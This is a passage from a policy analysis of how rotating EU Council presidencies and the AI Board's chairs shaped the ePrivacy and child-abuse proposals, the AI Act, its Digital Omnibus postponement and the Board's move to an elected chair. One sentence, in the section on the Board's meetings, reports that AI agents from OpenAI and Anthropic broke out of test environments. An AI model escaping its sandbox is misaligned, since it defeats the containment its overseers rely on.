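Even so, a better chair might only have made the proposal fail sooner. The Council took 49 months to agree its position, then negotiated with the Parliament for another 48 without a result. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement and considered the text outdated by newer technology and laws. Rules from 2002 remain in place.

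A law on advanced AI could go out of date much sooner. Even at METR's older, slower doubling rate, the time horizon of the best models would grow 128-fold in 49 months, the time the Council took to agree on its first position.

### Online child sexual abuse

The Commission's proposal of May 2022 would have let authorities order messaging services to search private messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones, for images of child sexual abuse. Pingen (2025), in *CSAM Regulation*, attributes the years of stalemate that followed to disputes over privacy, encryption and surveillance.

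The main obstacle to agreement in the Council was a blocking minority, not the change of chair. Belgium dropped a planned vote in June 2024 because it lacked enough support, and Hungary also failed to win enough that autumn. Poland then suggested leaving scanning voluntary, but governments that wanted mandatory orders refused. Denmark returned to mandatory scanning in the summer of 2025 and gave up when Germany opposed it in October. Denmark's next text made scanning voluntary, and the Council agreed on 26 November. TechRadar's *Chat Control* (2025) and Agence Europe's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament over child sexual abuse* both attribute the agreement to this change.

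Denmark succeeded with much the same idea that had failed under Poland a few months earlier. By then, governments on both sides had seen mandatory scanning fail under several chairs. They also had a deadline, because a temporary exemption allowing companies to scan voluntarily was due to lapse in April 2026. A longer-serving chair would have faced the same blocking minority, but it might have avoided Denmark's return to mandatory scanning, which Belgium and Hungary had already tried. That would have saved perhaps half a year out of three and a half.

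Since then, each chair has tried to finish before its term ended. Denmark held the first trilogue on 9 December 2025, but it was short and the two sides mostly presented their mandates, according to Agence Europe's *Online child sexual abuse material* (2025). According to a note from the Council of the EU, Cyprus aimed for a deal at the fifth trilogue on 29 June 2026. The two sides did not agree, and Cyprus's term ended the next day.

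Ireland held a sixth round of talks at the end of September, but it again ended without agreement on private messages (Rudl, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, 2026). Ireland now hopes to conclude on 8 December. The Parliament's negotiators insist that any search must target individual users, have a judge's approval and look only for known material. On 2 December, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, urged the Irish government to reach agreement without delay (O'Keeffe, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*, 2026).

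The end of a term puts useful pressure on a chair, but it can also tempt the chair to cut corners. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) describes a confidential letter in which German diplomats in Brussels reported that Ireland was considering approaching the leaders of the Parliament's political groups directly, bypassing their negotiators. The Irish presidency denied having contacted the leaders. The Parliament's negotiators know that if they hold out, they will face Lithuania instead from 1 January. Even a legal deadline did not force a deal. The temporary exemption lapsed, and the Parliament voted in the summer to bring it back.

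### The side that keeps its negotiator

The Parliament, by rough comparison, gives each law to one member, the rapporteur, who normally keeps it. According to the Council of the EU, Javier Zarzalejos has led the Parliament's work on the child abuse proposal since October 2022. He has negotiated with three Council presidencies in the trilogues alone. Jan Philipp Albrecht did the same job on the GDPR from 2012 until it became law.

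In all three recent cases the Parliament settled its position before the Council did, by 15 months on the GDPR, 39 months on ePrivacy and two years on child sexual abuse. Some of this lead may come from keeping the same person in charge. More of it probably comes from the Parliament needing only a simple majority to settle its position, and from its members not having to apply the law at home afterwards.

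A permanent negotiator does not guarantee a deal either. In the autumn of 2026 Zarzalejos had reached compromises with the Council, but the negotiators for the other political groups would not support them, according to the letter that Rudl describes. A longer-serving Council chair could likewise fail to win support from the governments it represented.

### When the chair wants the delay

A chair may also delay a law on purpose. Warntjen notes that a country's press pays more attention to the EU while it holds the chair, so a government may postpone a proposal that is controversial at home until that attention has faded. Other governments may find this hard to prove, because deliberate delay looks the same as neglect from outside.

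Vaznonytė (2018), in *Many Policies, Little Time*, tried to tell them apart for the 15 presidencies after the Lisbon Treaty took effect. She looked for laws that were pending during a country's presidency and that the country eventually voted against, then checked whether the Council had discussed them in those six months and whether the presidency's programme mentioned them. She also looked for another law in the same policy area that the same presidency did finish, since that would make a general lack of time a less likely explanation.

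Four of the 15 presidencies met Vaznonytė's conditions. In 2010 Spain left aside a law on road charges for lorries, and in 2011 Poland left aside one on seasonal workers from outside the EU. In 2015 Latvia left aside rules on workers sent abroad by their employers, and Luxembourg left aside rules on money market funds, which invest in short-term debt. The Latvian case is weaker than the others because the Commission did not make a proposal until 2016, and Vaznonytė leaves open how far Latvia was responsible. Without Latvia, the count is three in 15.

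Luxembourg had a large share of Europe's money market funds, many of which served customers in countries such as Japan, and it objected that the proposed limits ignored this business. Luxembourg held the presidency when the Commission raised the proposal at a meeting of finance ministers in October 2015, and it promised to look for consensus. A Luxembourg civil servant later told Vaznonytė that the country had stayed out of the discussions for six months to remain credible and neutral. When the law passed in 2017, only Luxembourg voted against it.

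During the same term, Luxembourg finished a law that made governments share information about their tax deals with companies. It needed unanimity and the Czech Republic threatened to veto it, but it passed nine months after the Commission proposed it. Leaked documents had exposed Luxembourg's own tax deals with multinationals a year earlier, so the government had a reputation to repair. The money market law needed only a qualified majority and had broad support. In these two cases, the chair's priorities mattered more than the voting rule.

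The civil servant's explanation fits Kleine's argument about chairs protecting their credibility, but a government that only wanted to protect its funds would also say this. The effect on the timetable was the same under either motive.

Three or four cases in 15 may be an undercount. The method starts from votes against a law, which governments seldom cast, so it would miss a chair that delayed a proposal, used the time to get the text changed and then voted in favour. It could also overcount by classing a busy term as a deliberate delay. Vaznonytė examined only the Latvian and Luxembourg cases in depth, using four interviews.

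Luxembourg's six-month presidency accounted for only part of the delay, since the Commission made its proposal in 2013 and the Council did not agree a position until the middle of 2016. With a term of two and a half years, Luxembourg could have delayed the proposal for five times as long, although it would have found this harder to justify after the Commission had asked about it in front of the other finance ministers. Warntjen suggests that a longer presidency could be held by several governments that together represent the whole EU. A country with a stake in a law could then step aside while one of its partners called the meetings.

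## The AI Act under successive presidencies

Seven countries chaired the Council while it worked on the AI Act, and none of them stopped work on it. The Commission proposed the law on 21 April 2021, during Portugal's term, and ministers adopted it on 21 May 2024, during Belgium's. The process took 37 months, which puts the Act among the slowest tenth of EU laws. But the Council agreed its own position in under 20 months, less than half the time it had needed for the GDPR.

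The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants or marks exams. Most other uses carry no duties or need only a notice that AI is involved. A system's category depends on its "intended purpose". This was a problem from the start, because a model that can answer questions, translate and write code has no single purpose. The Commission's proposal contained no rules for such general-purpose AI.

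### Four chairs, one draft

Portugal had ten weeks left in its presidency when the proposal arrived and used them for first meetings and workshops. Slovenia then had the Commission go through the whole text with delegations. It also held an informal meeting of ministers solely on the AI Act, where they backed a single law for all sectors. On 30 November 2021, a month before its term ended, Slovenia presented new versions of the first seven articles and three annexes.

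France did most of the drafting. According to its progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), France opened its term with a discussion of Slovenia's text and then wrote compromises for the other 78 articles, many of them based on written comments that governments had sent to Slovenia. By 17 May 2022 the working party had met 11 times on the proposal.

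France kept the Commission's basic design but eased the requirements on data quality and technical documentation, cut the fines for small companies and gave police forces more leeway. It also proposed that the Act apply 36 months after entering into force rather than 24, to give governments time to prepare, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French Presidency of EU Council specifies amount of fines applicable*.

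France's progress report ends with a list of unresolved issues, starting with the definition of AI, which some governments found too broad. Czechia followed this list closely. According to Burges Salmon's *EU AI Act further amendments expected potential progress to be made*, its work plan put the definition first, followed by the high-risk category, governance and national security, all of which were on France's list. In July, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers*, the Czech chair narrowed the definition to systems built with machine learning or "knowledge-based approaches".

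By late October 2022, Czechia was on its fourth compromise text. Ambassadors unanimously approved the final version on 18 November and sent it to ministers, who adopted it as the Council's position on 6 December (Council of the EU, 2022). These handovers preserved institutional memory about as well as anyone could expect. Each presidency started from its predecessor's text and knew which parts governments still disliked.

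### The rule that kept changing

General-purpose AI was the exception. The table shows what became of it under each chair.

| Chair | Rules for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| Portugal, first half of 2021 | None |
| Slovenia, second half of 2021 | Outside the Act unless somebody puts the system to a regulated use |
| France, first half of 2022 | Developers must meet several high-risk requirements if the system could have high-risk uses |
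| Czechia, second half of 2022 | Still covered, but the Commission will work out the duties later |
| Sweden, first half of 2023 | Council position unchanged, while the Parliament asks for duties on "foundation models" |
| Spain, second half of 2023 | Duties on all general-purpose models, with more for those that pose "systemic risk" |
| Belgium, first half of 2024 | Spain's deal becomes law |

Slovenia's version, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces in part, placed all the duties on whoever gave a general-purpose system a specific purpose. A software company that built a tool for screening job applicants on top of such a system would have carried them all, and the system's developer none.

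France deleted that article on 13 May 2022, seven weeks before its term ended. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) sets out three new articles in its place. If a general-purpose system might be put to a high-risk use, its developer would have to manage risks, control the quality of the training data, keep technical documents for ten years and make the system accurate and secure. The developer would also have to help the companies that built on it.

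The French text had two large gaps. It exempted small and medium-sized companies, whatever their systems could do. It also exempted larger developers that excluded high-risk uses in their instructions, provided that they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Developers that learned of widespread misuse had to act against it.

Four months later, Czechia kept general-purpose AI within the Act but removed the direct duties. According to Open Future's *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022), the Commission would decide how to apply these duties after studying the likely effects. The Council kept this approach in its position of December 2022.

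Three successive chairs proposed three different answers to the same question in under ten months. The ePrivacy Regulation went through something similar, but none of its versions won a majority for years, whereas governments accepted the Czech answer within two months. The changes may reflect the chairs' own views or the comments they received. The published drafts show what each chair wrote but seldom who asked for it, so readers can't tell which from the drafts.

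### How much ChatGPT explains

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 12 days after the ambassadors had approved the Council's text. Ministers adopted that text unchanged the following week. ChatGPT therefore influenced neither the Council's first position on general-purpose AI nor France's decision to bring such systems into the Act.

The release explains most of what came next. Slovenia, France and Czechia had all treated general-purpose AI as a component that someone might build into a high-risk product. None of their texts imposed duties on developers on the grounds that the model itself might be dangerous. The examples in the French definition included image recognition, speech recognition and translation.

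When Sweden took the chair in January 2023, the Council had already agreed its position, but negotiations could not start until the Parliament voted on its own on 14 June. In the meantime, the Parliament drafted duties for developers of foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt to their own purposes. The first trilogue took place on the day of the vote, two weeks before Sweden's term ended.

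Spain then had to win over governments whose agreed position included no such duties. It proposed to regulate models in tiers, with the strictest rules for the most powerful. Eunews' *Spanish presidency wants to close the European AI Act trilogues today* (2023), published on the morning of the final round, reported that France, Germany and Italy had resisted for weeks and asked for codes of conduct instead. In November the Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers and added codes of practice for models with systemic risk. Spain also told the other governments that the new rules would need more centralised oversight, with an AI Office for general-purpose models (Council of the EU).

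The Council and Parliament reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Under the Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations, unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer of such a model must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A draft from the last days of the talks, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), exempted open-source models from all but a few of these duties. The Act keeps a similar exemption, but not for models with systemic risk.

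As chair, France proposed binding duties for general-purpose AI, but 18 months later it was among the three governments that resisted them. One likely reason is that by then France had its own developer of such models, Mistral, founded in Paris in spring 2023. This reversal suggests that a compromise text is a poor guide to what the country in the chair wants for itself.

The changes of chair partly explain the swings of 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT, through its effect on the Parliament, explains the turn of 2023. This is a judgement based on timing, because there is no way to observe 2023 without ChatGPT. Spain's presidency may also have mattered. The Parliament faced elections in June 2024, and a chair less keen to finish by December 2023 might have settled for codes of conduct or run out of time. The studies of bargaining in the Council find that the chair has influence at just this late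 stage.

Belgium changed little. It presented the final text to ambassadors in January 2024 (Council of the EU), and they approved it in February, with France and Germany in favour. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a month into Hungary's term.

### The omnibus and its deadline

The Act's duties on high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses it lists, such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2027 for systems in products that already need safety checks, such as lifts and medical devices. By autumn 2025 preparations were badly behind. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and many governments had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules.

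On 19 November 2025, while Denmark held the Council presidency, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would start once the Commission decided that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products. The Council and the Parliament had 256 days to pass it before 2 August 2026, when the original duties would otherwise take effect without the standards.

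Denmark had only six weeks left in its presidency, so nearly all the work fell to Cyprus, which circulated its first compromise text in late January. Governments responded with 226 pages of comments, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*. Delegations discussed the second text, dated 12 February, on 18 February, and 21 governments had sent written comments by early March. Cyprus circulated its third text on 5 March, and ambassadors approved a negotiating mandate on 13 March. That was 114 days after the proposal, compared with 594 days for the original Act.

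The Cypriot drafts were stricter than the Commission's proposal in some respects. Several governments disliked leaving the starting date to a Commission decision, and by February Cyprus had set fixed dates instead. The Commission had also wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems that fall under a listed use but that the companies judge harmless and so claim are exempt from the high-risk rules. France was the only government that had openly asked to abolish this duty. Cyprus's second text restored it in a simpler form (Council of the EU), and it is in the final law.

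The deadline also made governments wary of additions. Spain wanted a new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. In the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Finland objected that new prohibitions would push adoption closer to August, and Belgium supported the ban but did not want it to delay the legislation. The ban was still added, after a scandal over such images from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI.

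The telecommunications working party had negotiated the AI Act, but the omnibus went to the Antici Group, made up of the ambassadors' close aides, in a special format for simplification laws. This change drew almost no comment. A different unit of the Secretariat also handled the omnibus, according to the reference codes on the documents. Governments could still send their AI experts, and probably many did, but the staff who remembered why a clause was in the Act no longer automatically wrote the briefs.

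### A failed round and a quick concession

The first trilogue took place on 26 March. By 17 April officials had settled most of the text, but five topics remained open. The hardest was AI in regulated products. The Act divides the EU's product laws into two lists. It applies directly to products under the laws in Section A, but its requirements apply to products under the laws in Section B only through later amendments to those laws. The Parliament wanted to move some or all of the Section A laws to Section B.

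Ambassadors opposed this almost unanimously at their meeting on 22 April, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note prepared for the next round. At the second trilogue on 28 April, with 96 days left before the deadline, Cyprus offered the Parliament a package of six changes. One was a way to switch off parts of the Act where a product law already gave equal protection. The Parliament's negotiators briefly seemed ready to accept the package, but then refused.

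Two days later Cyprus asked ambassadors how much further they would go and gave them four options. Option A kept the existing package, options B and C each widened it, and option D moved the law on machinery to Section B. The deal of 6 May, which negotiators closed in the early hours of the 7th, combined C and D. Medical devices, toys and lifts stayed in Section A, so the Parliament gave up most of its demand. But in two weeks the Council had conceded the machinery change, which nearly all its members opposed. The Parliament could wait longer than the Council, which needed the postponement by August and whose chair had to leave in June.

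The remaining steps were formal and went quickly. The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June. Employment and health ministers adopted the law on 29 June, the day before Cyprus's term ended, which they could do because any formation of the Council can pass a text on which ambassadors have already agreed (Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026)). The law took 222 days from proposal to adoption, about a third of the average for such laws. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the 2 August deadline. The Spanish law firm Garrigues described the timing as "at the very last minute" in its note *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

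### What moved

| Rule | Original start | Start under the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on high-risk uses that the Act lists | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
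| Ban on sexual images without consent and on child abuse material | No such ban | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The last row matters most for advanced AI. Governments postponed the duties on particular uses, but the omnibus did not change the starting date for general-purpose models. It also gave the AI Office sole charge of more of the systems that developers build on their own models.

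For those uses, the delay does more than move the dates, because the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Union's final regulation moves this cut-off along with the duties and confirms that a company can keep selling new units of an exempt model. A hiring tool that goes on sale in October 2027 can therefore stay on sale for years without meeting any of the high-risk requirements. Under the old dates, it would have had to meet them from its first day. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. How many other systems stay exempt depends on how often developers redesign them. Software built on the newest models changes constantly, so the exemption probably helps mainly simpler tools that stay in use unchanged.

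### Finished, amended, loosened

The arguments for the postponement are practical. The regulation's preamble cites delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities, and argues that applying the duties on time would have raised costs disproportionately. In a press release republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, Cyprus defended the postponement as bringing more legal certainty, more proportionate rules and more even application across the EU. Ireland told the other governments that fixed extensions were essential for legal certainty. Without standards, even careful companies could interpret the same duty differently, and national authorities could disagree with their interpretations.

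When France chaired the Council in 2022, it proposed 36 months of preparation, but the final Act allowed only 24 for most rules. Under France's proposal, counting from August 2024, the duties on listed uses would have started in August 2027, only four months before the date in the omnibus. Defenders of the postponement could also make this argument, but they seem not to have done so.

Opposition within the Council was mild. Agence Europe reported in February that Bulgaria, Germany, Denmark and Finland wanted to keep the original timetable. But in its written comments on the second Cypriot text, Denmark said that a targeted extension should be the omnibus's main objective, so either Denmark changed its position or Agence Europe meant the timetable in the Commission's proposal. Belgium voted for the law but regretted the extra time for marking AI-generated content, arguing that delaying protection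 against deepfakes carried considerable risk (Council of the EU, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

The deal had less support in the Parliament, which approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. More than a third of those voting therefore did not support it. The abstentions are hard to interpret because the same text banned "nudification" apps, which few members would have wanted to vote against. Campaign groups such as European Digital Rights attacked the Commission's simplification plans as a rollback of people's digital rights.

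The critics' best argument is that the delay discourages companies from preparing for the next deadline. A firm that spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained nothing over one that waited. As the next deadline approaches, more firms will wait, the standards bodies will feel less pressure, and the case for another delay will be stronger.

Rotation did not stop the EU from finishing a complicated law, or from amending it in a third of the usual time while one of its smallest members held the presidency. The EU also loosened long-term duties before they began to apply, and no trio programme or secretariat prevented this. But the loosening is weak evidence against rotation in particular, because the Commission, which does not rotate, proposed it, and the causes lay with standards bodies and national governments. A chair with a five-year term would have faced the same missing standards and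 would probably have asked for the same delay, perhaps a year sooner.

The rotating system does look weak in that missing year. Between August 2024 and November 2025, Hungary, Poland and Denmark held the chair, and the Council had no proposal on the AI Act to consider. No presidency was responsible for checking whether the standards would be ready, and the trio programme of Poland, Denmark and Cyprus did not mention the Act. An earlier warning might have left time to press the standards bodies, or to postpone only the duties that depended on the standards. Instead, governments had eight months to choose between a blanket delay and rules that few companies could follow with confidence.

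The duties could be postponed again. The omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidelines on AI in regulated products by 1 August 2027, and the Commission has complained that this is too early to do them properly. Lithuania will hold the Council presidency in the first half of 2027, and Greece will hold it when the duties on listed uses start that December. If the standards are late again and a second postponement takes as long as the first, the Commission would have to propose it by the end of March 2027 to finish before the duties start.

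## The European AI Board: from six-month chairs to an elected one

Governments could raise the problem of late standards at the AI Board. The Board met in Brussels on 24 March 2025, with Poland in the chair, eight months before the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties. According to the minutes, the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), several national representatives stressed how much the AI Act depended on the standards, and the Board agreed to give the subject its own item at the next meeting. But the Board's job is to advise and coordinate, so it had no power to make the standards bodies work faster.

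Like the Council, the Board has had a new country in the chair every six months. In November 2026 its members endorsed new rules under which they will elect a chair for two years. How much that helps depends on what the chair controls, and the chair controls much less than a Council presidency does.

### What the chair controls

According to the European Commission's *Article 65*, which reproduces the part of the AI Act that set up the Board, each government designates one representative for three years, renewable once. The representatives advise the Commission and their own governments, comment on draft guidelines and compare how national authorities apply the Act. The AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, serves as the Board's secretariat, and its staff attend meetings without a vote.

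The *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024) divide the running of the Board between the AI Office and the chair, and give the AI Office the larger share.

| Task | AI Office | Chair | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling meetings | Calls them after consulting the chair | Can require a meeting, as can a majority of members | 3(1) |
| Agenda | Writes the draft | Gives a view on the draft | 4(1) |
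| Documents | Sends them at least seven days ahead | Can allow three days in urgent cases | 5 |
| Decisions | No vote | Declares a consensus, or calls a vote if any member wants one | 6 |
| Sub-groups | Proposes their tasks and chairs them | Gives a view on their tasks | 7(1), 7(6) |
| Minutes | Writes the draft | Takes responsibility for the text | 11(1) |

A Council presidency can stall a file by giving its working party no meetings. The chair of the AI Board could not do that, because the AI Office calls the meetings and runs the sub-groups where officials do the detailed work. This gives the Commission most of the scheduling power. Members have some protection against misuse of that power. They adopt the agenda at the start of each meeting and can change it (Article 4(3)), and if three governments give reasons for adding an item, the AI Office "should" add it.

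In March 2025 the Polish chair introduced each of the six main items, then gave the floor first to officials from the Commission or the AI Office.

The Board also loses less knowledge than a Council working party does when its chair changes. The chair is one of the 27 representatives, so when Hungary's turn ended, its representative could stay on as an ordinary member. Over a full three-year term, a representative would serve under at least six chairs, but many of their colleagues would stay the same.

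The written record is less detailed, because the minutes usually attribute views to "several AI Board members" without naming them. In March 2025 the members agreed that anyone who wanted a position on the record would have to say so while speaking. A later chair can therefore learn from the minutes that several governments wanted longer consultations, but not which ones to contact.

### Ten meetings, five chairs

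The Board held its first official meeting on 10 September 2024, after a preparatory one in June, according to Agence Europe's *AI Board holds first orientation meeting*. Under the rules, Hungary's formal term as the first chair began at the next meeting, on 10 December, and ended on 31 December, so it lasted three weeks and included only one meeting. Every chair since has had two meetings, according to the European Commission's published list of dates.

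| Chair | Meetings | Main subjects in the published accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | December 2024 | AI literacy, national authorities, code of practice for general-purpose models, guidelines on banned uses |
| Poland | March and June 2025 | In March: national authorities, standards, the same code, a briefing on AI safety |
| Denmark | October and December 2025 | Reform of the Board's own rules |
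| Cyprus | March and June 2026 | Digital Omnibus, Cloud and AI Development Act, code on marking AI-generated content |
| Ireland | September and November 2026 | Advanced models, incidents, enforcement, cybersecurity, the Board's new rules |

Work on the code of practice for general-purpose models continued under three of these chairs. The code is a voluntary text that developers can follow to show that they meet the Act's duties. Independent experts led the drafting and reported on progress at Hungary's meeting, according to the European Commission's *Second meeting of the AI Board* (2024). The AI Office discussed the third draft with the Board under Poland. The Commission and the Board confirmed the finished code as adequate on 1 August 2025, a month into Denmark's turn and one day before the duties took effect.

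The code on marking AI-generated content went through just as smoothly. The Board saw the second draft in March 2026 and the final version in June, both while Cyprus was chair, and confirmed the code on 9 July, when Ireland had held the chair for nine days. But in 2021 and 2022, three Council chairs took three different positions on general-purpose AI in under ten months. Those chairs wrote the drafts themselves, whereas the Board's chairs left the drafting to the experts and the AI Office.

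The Board's subjects do vary. The European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026) reports that Cyprus briefed the Board on the Digital Omnibus in March 2026, one week after ambassadors approved the Council's mandate. Under Ireland's chairmanship, the Board gave more attention to advanced models. The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026) describes a September discussion of new capabilities, recent incidents, and the tools regulators would need to evaluate such systems. In November the members reviewed capabilities and incidents again, along with the automation of AI research.

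Ireland's priorities may have had little to do with this. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed over the summer that their AI agents had broken out of test environments, and almost any chair would have wanted to hear about that. It is more telling that the subject had dropped off the agenda earlier. In March 2025 the AI Office's safety team briefed the Board on technical developments, and members showed keen interest in closer cooperation on AI safety. The accounts of the two meetings under Cyprus, including Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*, list no discussion of what new models could do. Both accounts are short and may leave things out. If they are complete, the Board went at least nine months without such a discussion, from December 2025 to September 2026. At the current rate of growth, the time horizon METR measures increases more than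 fivefold in that time.

An elected chair would not automatically close such a gap, because the AI Office drafts the agenda. The Commission wrote most of these accounts, so any disagreement over what the Board should discuss is unlikely to appear in them.

### Twenty months to replace the rotation

The 2024 rules made the rotation temporary. Article 2(5) named Hungary, Poland and Denmark as chairs until the end of 2025, and required the Board to decide by 1 January 2026 how to select later chairs and how long they should serve. Changing the rules needed a two-thirds majority, or 18 of the 27 members, while an ordinary opinion needs only 14.

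In March 2025 a representative, whose country the minutes do not give, proposed a sub-group to review the rules, and the Board created it by consensus. By the end of September the Board looked set to have an elected head from early 2026, according to Luca Bertuzzi's report for the regulatory news service MLex, *EU AI regulators’ body set to change leadership structure to elected head* (2025).

Bertuzzi's *EU Commission's influence in AI regulatory body facing challenge* (2025) reports that Austria went further in October, proposing a broad revision that would clarify the AI Office's role, change the procedures for meetings and decisions, and redefine how the Board relates to its working groups. An elected chair would gain influence, and the Commission would lose some. Members now had to decide how independent of the Commission the Board should be and how long its chair should serve.

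The Board's members were due to discuss the plan for an elected chair on 24 October 2025. In early November they were heading for a reform in stages, according to Bertuzzi's *EU AI regulators' body set for staged reform* (2025), but had not settled the length of the mandate or the number of renewals. They might have elected the first chair in December. By late November the plan had stalled because governments could not agree on how to change the rules, and Bertuzzi's *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* (2025) predicted that rotation would continue for six more months. Cyprus took the chair in January 2026, and Ireland followed in July.

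The stall has possible explanations, but they are hard to prove. Electing a chair with a purely ceremonial role would be a small change, but Austria had tied the election to a stronger chair, which gave governments content with the AI Office's role a reason to hesitate. Countries next in line also stood to lose their turns as chair. The delay gave Cyprus and Ireland a turn each, but Lithuania will not get the one it could have expected in January 2027.

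The Board endorsed its new rules on 18 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), members will elect the chair for two years, and the new rules will govern the next meeting, expected in early March. The AI Act's Advisory Forum, a body of companies, civil society groups and agencies, already had a similar model. According to the Commission, its members serve two years and elect their own co-chairs. Even so, the reform took 604 days from the Board's creation of the sub-group, compared with the 594 days the Council took to agree its position on the entire AI Act.

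The Commission's account highlights the new way of choosing the chair and mentions no change in the AI Office's role. The Board could not have granted Austria everything, because the Act makes the AI Office the secretariat and has it prepare the agenda. But the Board could have changed other points. The Act has the AI Office convene meetings "upon request of the Chair", whereas Article 3(1) of the 2024 rules let it call them on its own initiative after consulting the chair. Article 65 of the Act does not specify who chairs the sub-groups, and the Board's own rules gave that job to the AI Office.

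A representative designated in September 2024 will reach the end of a three-year term in September 2027, six months into the first elected mandate. If that person is the chair, their government will have to renew the appointment for the mandate to run its course. Unless the new rules guard against this, a government unhappy with how its representative was chairing the Board could easily end the mandate early by not renewing the appointment.

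At the present pace of about four meetings a year, a chair with a two-year term will run about eight. That is enough to follow up on promises made the year before, if the chair chooses to.

### What a permanent chair did for foreign policy

When the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009, the High Representative and her diplomats took over as chairs of most foreign policy working parties, while the rotating presidency kept those on trade and development. Häge (2020), in *Allocating political attention in the EU’s foreign and security policy*, used the trade and development groups as a comparison, because anything other than the new chair that changed the Council's habits around 2009 should have affected them too.

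Häge measured the meeting time of 37 working parties, in half-days, over 28 half-years from 2001 to 2014. That gives 1,036 observations, with 18 half-years before the change and 10 after it. If a long-serving chair brings continuity, a working party's meeting time should change less from one half-year to the next. The model for the size of that change is:

ln(expected change) = α + β₁T + β₂L + β₃A + β₄TA + β₅TL + β₆AL + β₇TAL

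T counts half-years. L is 0 before the treaty and 1 after it, and A distinguishes the foreign and security policy groups from the trade and development ones. The effect of the new chair should appear mainly in β₆ and β₇, which capture any shift in level or trend after 2009 that occurred in only one set of groups.

The agenda did not become steadier, as the predicted changes in the foreign policy groups stayed level throughout. In the groups that still had rotating chairs, they rose slightly after 2009, which is weak evidence in favour of the permanent chair, but the rise was not statistically significant.

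Häge also tested whether a neutral, expert chair needs fewer meetings to get through the same business. The number of foreign policy meetings rose slowly before 2009 and then levelled off, but neither its level nor its trend changed significantly.

Attention also shifted little between subjects. Meetings on arms exports took a larger share straight after the change, and a steep rise in meetings on Africa stopped. The clear exception was security and defence, which lost a great deal of meeting time. The EU launched more than 20 civilian and military missions between 2003 and 2009, but none in the first two and a half years under Catherine Ashton.

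Häge thinks the person holding the post mattered more than the post itself. Javier Solana, Ashton's predecessor, did not chair the Council's meetings and had fewer resources, yet he and his officials helped put various missions on its agenda. On this reading, Ashton had the tools but lacked the motivation or ability to use them. That may be a little hard on her because, as Häge acknowledges, she also had to build a diplomatic service from nothing.

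The study could miss some real benefits because it counts only a sudden break around the end of 2009 as an effect of the chair. It would not detect a slow improvement over Ashton's five years. Häge noticed several changes of trend about halfway through her term, in subjects such as disarmament and consular affairs, but could not attribute them to the new chair. The data stop just after she left office, so they don't show what a successor with an established diplomatic service would do. Foreign policy also moves from crisis to crisis whoever is in the chair.

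Another reason for caution is that rotation had never disturbed foreign policy very much. In Häge's earlier data on the whole Council, the country in the chair accounted for about 8% of the monthly variation in time spent on foreign affairs, on the corrected calculation, compared with 27% for telecommunications. The 8% may be slightly too low because five of the 20 years came after the permanent chair took over. A permanent chair can only smooth out swings caused by rotation, so it might have more effect in fields where those swings are large.

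The AI Board's chair has never controlled its timetable, as the chair of a Council working party does. An elected chair therefore has fewer swings in the timetable to smooth out and less power to do so, which makes the change less promising for AI oversight than it would be in a working party.

### Longer mandates elsewhere

Several bodies that do comparable work have settled on longer mandates, or on some other way to bridge the handover.

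| Body | Chair | Term | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Data Protection Board | Head of a national authority, whom the members elect | Five years, renewable once | Binding decisions when national authorities disagree over a case |
| BEREC, the body of EU telecoms regulators | Head of a national regulator, whom the members elect | One year, normally with a year as vice-chair before and after | Opinions and guidelines |
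| EU banking, securities and insurance authorities | Full-time and independent of national authorities | Five years, renewable once | Binding decisions in some disputes |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Official from a member country, whom the members choose | Two years since 2020, one year before | Public lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering |
| AI Board from 2027 | National representative, whom the members elect | Two years | Advice |

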